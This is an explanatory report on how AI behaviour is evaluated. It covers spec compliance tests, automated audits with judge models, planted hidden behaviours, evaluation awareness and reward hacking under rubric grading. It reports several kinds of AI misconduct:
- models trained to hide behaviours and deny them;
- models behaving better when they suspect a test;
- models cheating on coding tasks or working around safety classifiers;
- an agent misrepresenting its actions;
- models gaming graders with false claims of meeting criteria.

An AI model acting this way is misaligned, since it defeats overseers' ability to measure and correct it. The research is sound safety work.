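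OpenAI's own test, released in March 2026, has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe expected some increase because the spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, so it may have benefited from interpreting the rules the same way when it replied and when it graded.

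Each prompt comes with a short rubric stating what compliance means for that prompt. Guo and Wolfe write that the spec should be enough in theory, but that the rubrics made the grading more accurate. Evidently even OpenAI's own model could not always infer OpenAI's intent from the spec alone.

### A broken rule or an unclear one

When two agents give different replies, the cause may lie in an agent or in the rules. The refund agent could produce any of these cases:

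| Finding | The airline's rules | The two replies | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent broke a clear rule | Customers can cancel for a full refund within 24 hours of booking. | One agent says 24 hours, the other says 90 days. | The agent |
| The rule permits both replies | Answer questions about refunds accurately. | One agent answers the question. The other also mentions compensation that the customer hadn't asked about. | The rule, if the airline prefers one reply |
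| Two rules conflict | Answer any question from the person who paid. Never discuss another passenger's booking. | A woman asks about a ticket she bought for her brother. One agent answers, the other refuses. | The rules |

Only the 90-day reply is a counterexample. The agent that did not mention compensation broke no rule. In the case of the brother's ticket, any reply breaks a rule, so a violation there is not evidence of a defect in the agent, and retraining it would not help.

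To tell the cases apart, a tester can try to write a reply that satisfies every rule that applies. If she can't, the rules conflict. If she can, she checks whether the agents' replies satisfy the rules too. This still takes judgment, because borderline cases, context and differing values can leave people unsure whether a reply breaks a rule.

Developers may deliberately leave a rule open to different responses. When a user in danger asked how to build self-defense tools, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer alternatives and others offered nothing, but the judges passed every reply. Zhang and colleagues call this a lack of detail in the spec. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating its judgment. A developer that relies on judgment has to accept some variation.

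Conflicts are easier to establish from the text. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, argue that behavior is an unreliable guide to them. Models may disagree because of their training, and a conflict that all models resolve the same way causes no disagreement. The researchers define a conflict between two rules of equal authority as follows, where P is the condition under which a rule applies and Q is what it then requires:

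there is a situation s in which P₁ and P₂ both hold, and no reply satisfies both Q₁ and Q₂

Equal authority matters because a higher-ranked rule in the Model Spec overrides a lower one. Xie and colleagues' tool, VeriSpec, split the August 2026 version into 405 rules and grouped related ones. Claude Opus 5 then had to name a concrete situation for each conflict it reported and explain why nothing else in the document resolved it. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers accepted five. When the researchers dropped these requirements, the model reported 221 conflicts, of which three were real.

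In one accepted case, a developer's software needs only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. Another accepted case fits the definition less well. A mother who has described putting her child at risk asks the model to tell her she isn't a bad mom. One rule permits the model to be polite to avoid making certain worries worse, and another forbids flattery. The first rule is only a permission, so a model that declined to reassure her would satisfy both.

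On Anthropic's alignment blog, Zhang and colleagues had reported thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in OpenAI's spec. That count isn't directly comparable with VeriSpec's five, because one conflict can surface in many scenarios, VeriSpec ignores ambiguity, and OpenAI revised the spec in between. Still, VeriSpec's result is a reminder that a few rules may account for many disagreements.

Disagreement can also help people repair an unclear rule. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had models from different companies classify conversations as harassment, hate speech or nonviolent crime. Wherever the models differed, an AI system traced the disagreement to a passage in the definition and proposed an edit, which a person accepted or rejected. The harassment definition grew to over 300 lines. On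 conversations not used in the editing, the detailed definitions reduced disagreement by a factor of up to 57 compared with one-paragraph versions.

Even with the full document, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT model in the test, disagreed with the other models about ten times as often as the larger GPT models did. Disagreement may therefore come from a weak model instead of an unclear rule. If clarifying the rule removes the disagreement, the problem was probably the rule, and if only a stronger model removes it, the problem was probably the weaker model. Neither result proves that the rule is good, because models can agree on how to apply a bad definition.

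### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose most travel websites say that airlines refund bereavement fares up to 90 days after purchase, and every model learned this in training. An airline with a stricter policy could compare answers from a dozen models and find that they all agree, because all of them would mislead the customer in the same way. Rewording the question wouldn't expose the error either if each model repeats it every time.

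*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking, and agreement as only weak evidence that an answer is right. Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions on a legal test correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model knew the answer, but it was often outvoted.

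Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would jointly accept 1%. In one of the paper's tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With those correlations, the models in this example would jointly accept 4.2% and 3.3%. The measured shares were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. These are higher because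 the real models were less accurate than those in the example, but the gap is still only 0.9 percentage points. A second way of reading the models' activity gave a slight difference in the opposite direction.

Testers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. For example, a tester can ask two models whether a fare is refundable and, separately, whether it is nonrefundable. If both models say yes to both questions, they have accepted the same false claim, because the fare can't be both. After correcting for models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. The check misses models that consistently call a nonrefundable fare refundable, because they don't contradict themselves.

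Zhang and colleagues also found a problem in a case where the models agreed. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges flagged every refusal because the Model Spec states that no topic is off limits and includes a similar example in which the model should help a tobacco company. The researchers see a tension between the spec's rules on accuracy and on presenting all viewpoints, but the tobacco example makes it at least as plausible that the models all broke a fairly clear rule. The judges would have missed this case if they had read only replies on which the models disagreed, so a tester who uses disagreement to choose what to read should add a random sample of replies on which the models agree.

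## Automated audits scored by a judge model

Automated audits use language models for two time-consuming jobs, inventing test situations and reading the replies. One model, the auditor, sets up a scenario and plays everyone in it except the target, which is the model being tested. A judge model then reads and scores the transcript. Anthropic developed two open-source tools of this kind, Petri and Bloom, and now cites audit scores when it releases a new model.

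### One tool to explore, another to measure

In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short seed instruction in ordinary language, such as "find out whether the agent hides refund conditions when honesty would cost the airline money". The auditor model turns this into a conversation. It can write the airline's instructions to the agent, play a grieving customer, and make up the result when the agent looks up a booking. If the agent answers honestly, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another message. It can also write the opening words of the agent's reply. A violation after such an opening is weaker evidence, because the agent might never have begun that way on its own. The judge model scores each transcript for qualities such as deception, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

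In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Some models found apparent wrongdoing in a simulated company's files and tried to report it without being asked, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A reader can see the problem from one such transcript without knowing how often it happens.

Bloom estimates how often. It is the tool that WILT extends with a stronger search, and Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

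1. A model reads a description of the behavior, along with any example transcripts, and writes a detailed account of what to look for.
2. It invents many scenarios that might bring the behavior out.
3. The auditor acts out each scenario with the target, without rewinding or writing the target's words.
4. The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behavior.

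The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behavior and Bloom to measure how widespread it is. But the rate applies only to the invented scenarios. A rate of 20% for the refund agent means that it misled a simulated customer in a fifth of the scenarios designed to make it do so. The share of real customers it misleads could be far lower.

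Petri's average scores have the same limit. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends using them mainly to compare models. The absolute scores depend on how many seed instructions give the target a chance to misbehave, which is largely arbitrary. An airline that doubled the share of seeds about refunds could roughly double its agent's average deception score without changing the agent.

Anthropic later handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that other developers would see its results as neutral. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom now runs on Petri's software. The two now differ mainly in that a researcher writes Petri's scenarios, while Bloom generates its own from a description.

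### What developers do with the scores

Anthropic says Petri has been part of the testing of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic also runs a larger audit of its own in the same style. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary, reports that the April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview had 2,300 sessions drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with scores on roughly 30 qualities.

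The public sees the results mostly as comparisons between models. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June, it reported that the model had a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the model in September, reports a slight regression from Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 more readily accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify, but it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the system card for Mythos 5.2 still has a section on the audit.

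The scores also support claims about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly on the basis of the company's alignment assessment, which includes the audit. But some failures are too rare for an audit to find easily. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If each of 2,300 audit sessions resembled one of those outputs, the audit would have at most about a one-in-five chance of including even one case (1 − 0.9999²³⁰⁰). An auditor improves those odds by staging situations that tempt the model to misbehave, but can stage only those that a person or a model has thought of.

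### Checking the judge on forty transcripts

Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors and compared these scores with those of 11 judge models. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both sets of scores give the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

With only 40 transcripts, the estimates are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus and from about 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet. Both judges scored the same transcripts, so a direct comparison between them would be more precise than these overlapping intervals suggest. Opus was also the best of 11, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to chance. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes these two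 models made, which they think partly explains the good results.

The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviors, so each behavior had only three or four. The correlation therefore can't show whether the judge is reliable on any particular behavior, such as misleading a customer. It is also weak evidence about false positives. Suppose 20 of the 40 transcripts were harmless and the judge flagged none of them. Its true false positive rate could still be as high as 14%, since a judge with that rate would flag none of 20 harmless transcripts about 5% of the time. Correcting for such errors would take far more labels when the behavior is rare.

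Opus and the human labelers agreed most consistently on the lowest and highest scores. Gupta and colleagues examined the few large disagreements and found no systematic cause. Some of these transcripts were full of jargon, and in others the behavior was borderline. The lack of a systematic cause is encouraging, but a pattern would be easy to miss in so few cases.

The researchers also had judges score the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially on transcripts with high averages. A tester can reduce this variation by averaging several judgments, but averaging won't correct a judge that gives a harmless apology an 8 every time.

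### How a cutoff changes the rate

A rank correlation also doesn't measure how severe a judge is. If a judge scores every transcript two points higher than people do, the correlation is still 1 because the order is unchanged, but more transcripts reach the cutoff of 7.

Suppose a judge reads ten conversations with the refund agent and gives them these scores for misleading the customer:

1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9

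Three of the ten scores are 7 or higher, so the reported rate is 30%. If the judge scored everything one point higher, the two 6s would become 7s and the rate would be 50%. Moving the cutoff has a similar effect. The table compares this agent with a second one, whose scores are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8 and 9.

| Cutoff | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 60% | 40% |
| 6 or more | 50% | 40% |
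| 7 or more | 30% | 40% |
| 8 or more | 20% | 30% |
| 9 or more | 10% | 10% |

The first agent looks worse with a cutoff of 5 and better with a cutoff of 7. Both results are correct, because the first agent is often slightly misleading, while the second is usually honest but occasionally very misleading. The airline has to decide which is worse. Researchers also use different cutoffs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later project by a group that overlaps with Bloom's, counted scores of 5 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Publishing all the scores would let readers apply their own cutoff. Bloom can also report the average score, which is 4.9 for the first agent and 4.4 for the second.

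Scores also depend on which model acts as the auditor. In one test, Gupta and colleagues had several auditors act out the same scenarios with a target that was meant to become increasingly peppy over a conversation. The target scored only about one point higher than a normal model when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about six points higher with the other auditors. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor failed to bring out the behavior. In another test, changing how much the auditor reasoned changed the ranking of four Claude models, although Sonnet 4.5 ranked best in nearly every version. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish Bloom's settings with every result.

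### Faults that researchers plant on purpose

Nobody knows how often a real model shows most of these behaviors, so an audit can't be checked against the true rate. Researchers instead give a model a known fault and test whether the audit detects it.

Gupta and colleagues made ten altered versions of Claude models, each instructed to show a quirk such as flattering the user. They hid the instructions from the auditor and the judge, and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and with its unaltered baseline. Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the altered model for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as much, so Bloom arguably failed to separate the two models because it had correctly detected self-promotion in both.

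Telling two models apart is easier than measuring how often either one shows a behavior. A judge that flagged a third of harmless conversations would still separate a heavily altered model from its baseline, though it would overstate the rate for both. Bloom also had an unusually good description of the behavior, because the researchers gave it the same text they had used to instruct the altered model.

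AuditBench withholds the description. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways:

- They trained the model on 3,000 example conversations that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
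- They trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behavior in this model.

The models often confessed to their planted behaviors when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession produced 56 models.

An investigator agent, powered by Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if a classifier marked any of the ten guesses correct. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had a helper model write fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target's training against confession was less effective.

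Access to summaries of Petri's transcripts lowered the success rate slightly, to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behavior. With the summaries, the investigator identified a model that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri, but identified a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Investigators that read the summaries asked the target roughly a third as many questions, and half of them used those questions to pursue themes from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern dramatic situations like sabotage, so the result partly reflects a mismatch between the seeds and the planted faults. It is still a reason for caution when using an audit's summary to choose what to read next.

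### From planted faults to natural ones

The same 14 behaviors were much easier to find in some models than in others. Averaged over tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviors from documents and received the milder training against confession, but in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned them from example conversations and received the stronger training. Because success depends so much on how a fault was planted, neither figure is a good estimate of how often investigators would find faults that arose unintentionally.

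Natural faults could be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, while natural faults may emerge more diffusely. The best tool worked mainly on models that had learned their planted behavior from documents, and natural faults seldom arise from training on 40,000 documents that describe them. A natural fault might also appear only once in a million conversations, while a planted behavior such as constant flattery shows up in ordinary replies.

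But some natural faults should be easier to find than planted ones. The AuditBench models were trained to hide their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4, which reminisced about a childhood in China when asked for a holiday essay, presumably was not trained to hide this habit, and a suitable question brings it out. Audits of models with planted faults are therefore a better guide to what an audit can miss than to how often it succeeds. If an investigator overlooks a strong interest in animal welfare that researchers deliberately planted, a clean result on a new model should not give us much confidence that the model has no faults.

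### Audits that look staged

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a real customer. The auditor has to invent a workplace, and implausible details can reveal the test. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends back any that look unrealistic to be rewritten. Researchers also rewrote the existing seeds by hand. Together, the two changes led to a median reduction of 47.3% in signs that Claude models had recognized the test.

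Making the scenarios more realistic also led several models to take fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Judging from the transcripts, some models missed the temptation because it was buried in ordinary material, so the improved score may not mean that they resisted it.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure realism by showing a judge an audit transcript next to a real one and asking it to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so 50% would mean that it can't tell the two apart. In their main experiment, the auditor set a coding task with a test that no honest solution could pass and told the target not to change the tests. The win rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented everything and 32.8% when it could use system prompts, tool definitions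 and codebases from real deployments.

The extra realism didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated, which is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of that model. But the judge still spotted the audit in two-thirds of pairs, so the experiment can't show how the model would behave if it were convinced the task was real.

Real materials help little when the situation itself is suspicious. In another scenario, the target learned that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent the shutdown. With the real materials alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when the user had asked for something harmful. Dangerous situations are rare and strange, so an audit of one may look staged however well the auditor prepares it.

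More recent models give stronger reasons for concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line telling the model it was in a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. An explicit announcement is also a much stronger cue than an odd detail in a scenario. Still, the result is direct evidence that a current model can behave differently when it has reason to think someone is testing it.

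Anthropic tries to detect such awareness by having an investigator examine each audit transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity. A judge then scores how far awareness of a test influenced what the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. This rate also depends on a judge and a cutoff. cheema mainly objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes Mythos 5.2 look slightly or much better than it is.

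### Judges from the target's own family

A judge may also favor models from its own developer, either because its standards of good behavior match theirs or because it scores their style more highly. Bloom's published comparison of 16 models used Claude Opus 4.1 as both auditor and judge, and some of the 16 were Claude models. In its first trial, Anthropic's tool Petri ranked Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as the least risky model, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

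Models sometimes prefer their own work. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test this by asking four Claude models to choose the best of several poems, code snippets or interviews, one of which was supposedly their own. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias. Claude Sonnet 4 picked its own work less often when it had more time to reason, mostly because it pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge. An audit's judge has a similar conflict of interest when it scores a model from its own family, but it is expected to return a score rather than decline.

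For Petri 2.0, Anthropic had three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, score each transcript and averaged their scores. If each judge scored its own family 0.3 points too leniently, averaging would reduce that advantage to 0.1. Models from all three companies would get the same advantage, so comparisons among them would be fair, but a model from a fourth company would get none and would look slightly worse than it should. This bias could have affected Grok 4, from xAI, which stood out for deceiving users. However, the researchers read the transcripts and found that Grok repeatedly acted without permission and then misrepresented what it had done, so favoritism is unlikely to explain the whole result.

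Kissane and colleagues tested whether a judge model's assessment of an audit's realism depends on which model was audited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 each judged ten audits of Claude and ten of DeepSeek. One judge was much more skilled than the other, but the target model had no noticeable effect on either. This is weak evidence against favoritism in audits generally, because the test used one scenario and the judges assessed realism instead of misconduct.

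*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's stated reasoning can also sway a judge that reads it. It can mislead people too. When peralice first skimmed Fable 5.2's flagged runs, the flags looked like false positives because the model described its solutions so plausibly. But the code used different numbers from the descriptions.

### Transluce's proposals for judging

To make judges more reliable, Transluce, the lab behind the propensity bound, recommends that testers write rubrics while looking at real examples of the model's behavior, which reveal edge cases that are hard to foresee. It also recommends that the judge's verdicts be a good substitute for human ones. The lab's repairs to its own self-harm rubric, which had counted advice to put ice on the skin as a match, show why this is worth the effort.

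Transluce also recommends that testers look for new behaviors whenever a new model appears, even if the scenarios stay the same. Suppose an airline wrote its rubric for an agent that sometimes invented refund deadlines. A newer agent might get every deadline right. But it could steer customers away from refunds by describing the form as long and difficult, and still pass under the old rubric. Transluce suggests building tools that find unfamiliar behavior like this and show it to people, who can decide whether to add it to the rubric.

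Changing the rubric makes it harder to compare the new agent with the old one, and Transluce also wants measurements to stay consistent across models and over time. Its answer is to make evaluations easy to rerun with one change at a time, and to publish the data so that outsiders can challenge a rubric or propose a better one. The airline could keep the old agent's transcripts and have the judge rescore them with the new rubric. If the old agent's rate rises from 5% to 12% on the same conversations, the change comes from the rubric, and 12% is the figure to compare with the new agent's rate.

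## Rubrics under training pressure

Developers use rubric scores both to measure agents and as rewards in training, so a model learns to write whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because of a mistake in the rubric or its judge. Much of the research on this problem uses medical questions, for which doctors and language models have written thousands of rubrics.

### From a checklist to one number

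HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, grades answers with itemized rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a judge model checks only whether the answer meets it. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

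*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician asks about a hemophilia patient who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure keeps dropping. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 if the answer never directs the clinician to emergency help. The answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and no instruction to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25 points, or −12%.

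Yes-or-no questions make grading easier, but physicians still disagree on the answers. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with physicians' on HealthBench criteria, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the model and physicians was 0.698, slightly above the 0.672 among physicians.

To train a model with a rubric, developers have it write several answers to the same question. A grader model scores each answer against the rubric's criteria, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Shan and Shao (2026) explain one advantage of this method in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*: people can read the criteria behind a score, whereas a reward model's single number doesn't show what it is based on.

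In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compute the reward R with the formula below, where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not.

R = [ Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria ] / Σ |w| over all criteria

Suppose a user writes that her father has chest pain and a numb arm. The answer tells her to call an ambulance and adds that sweating is another warning sign.

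| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance at once | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Names at least two other warning signs | +5 | No | 0 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −5 | No | 5 |

The reward is (10 + 0 + 5) / 20 = 0.75. If the grader carelessly counts one warning sign as two, the reward rises to 1. A blank answer would get 0.25 because it avoids the bad advice.

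### One weak grader and one strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. For each subject, one run used a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the resulting answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on the training.

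Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If the grader newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the whole panel rejects the 3-point one, the rate is 30%.

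| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the new credits, by weight, were for criteria that the panel did not consider fully met. The model's 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine.

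Some of the rise could occur without any new exploitation. Once a model stops improving, it earns few new legitimate credits, so the grader's random errors make up more of the total. But random errors alone wouldn't keep raising the reward, and the weak grader's reward kept rising after the panel's had leveled off. Scores on HealthBench, which wasn't used in training, also point to a real decline. The model trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

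The exact percentages are less reliable than the trends. Mahmoud and colleagues call the rates lower bounds because a rejection counts only if it is unanimous, but a unanimous panel can still be wrong. On ordinary answers, the panel members scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with medical experts, compared with 80 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76 for GPT-4o-mini. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of machine-written rubrics, found that the measured exploitation rate depends heavily on how the final check is set up. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and grader's scores, three setups gave rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%.

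In the comparison with experts, the weak grader was only about four points worse than the strong one on ordinary medical answers, yet it allowed far more exploitation in training. Testing graders on ordinary answers may therefore not be enough to choose one for training.

### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. Three errors accounted for roughly a third each:

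- The grader accepts part of a compound requirement. For example, a criterion asks for at least three items, each with an explanation, and the grader credits an answer that merely mentions several.
- The grader treats something implied as if the answer had stated it. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a patient who asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer notes only that guidelines differ between regions, and the grader gives it credit for asking.
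- The grader matches the topic instead of the claim. One rubric asks for the fact that plasma increases more than red blood cells during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A grader makes this error if it accepts a general remark that pregnancy affects the blood.

The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better grader therefore seems to make fewer mistakes of the same types, although using one model to sort all the errors may have made the graders look more alike than they are.

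Fan and Yoon tested directly whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. GPT-5.5 may have missed some of this content, but probably not often enough to explain rates this high.

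Some trained models claim in their answers that they have met the grading criteria. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a search for such claims flagged 75.2% of one model's answers to science questions. When the researchers regraded the flagged answers with the same grader, this time instructed to ignore these claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Someone had to notice the trick before they could write that instruction.

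### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

Even a perfect grader checks only what the rubric lists. To separate the two problems, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the frontier panel compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric in hand, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

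| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges still had criteria, because their instructions listed the qualities in the table and included directions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These standards are sensible, but they favor the original model, whose answers were about a third as long. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where judges without the rubric preferred the original model in 407 of the 718 comparisons that weren't ties, or 57%.

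The most likely explanation is that most criteria reward an answer for mentioning something. In a sample of 12,956 RubricHub criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to content or features that should be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "absence" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The share of those that were met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations and that they didn't test the explanation by changing the criteria.

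An airline could easily make the same mistake with a rubric that gives points for mentioning the deadline, fee, form and customer-service number. That rubric will give higher scores to an agent that recites all four to every customer. Someone with a nonrefundable ticket might then have to read three paragraphs to learn that she can't get a refund.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts more of the blame on adding up the points. Suppose the chest-pain rubric had six more criteria, worth 5 points each, for advice on topics such as diet and exercise. An answer that met all six and named two warning signs but never mentioned an ambulance would score 40 out of 50, while one that said only "call an ambulance now" would score 15.

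The researchers tested this explanation by keeping the wording of the criteria and changing only how the points combined. They scored the models on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. The untrained model scored 54.1, and ordinary rubric training lowered this to 26.0. When a group of criteria counted only if every criterion in it was met, the trained model scored 34.9. Keeping the sum but making answers 42% shorter raised the score only to 27.1. Grouping therefore recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that adding up points contributes to the loss but leaves most of it unexplained.

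### Remedies before and during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to keep a model from relying on any one flaw in the rubric. At each training step, the method removes a random selection of the criteria, often 30% or 50%, and uses the rest to score all the answers to a question. As a result, a stock phrase that satisfies "well organized" earns points only some of the time. The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions from other collections. Later in training, dropout raised the scores Claude gave by up to 3 percentage points in medicine and 7 in science.

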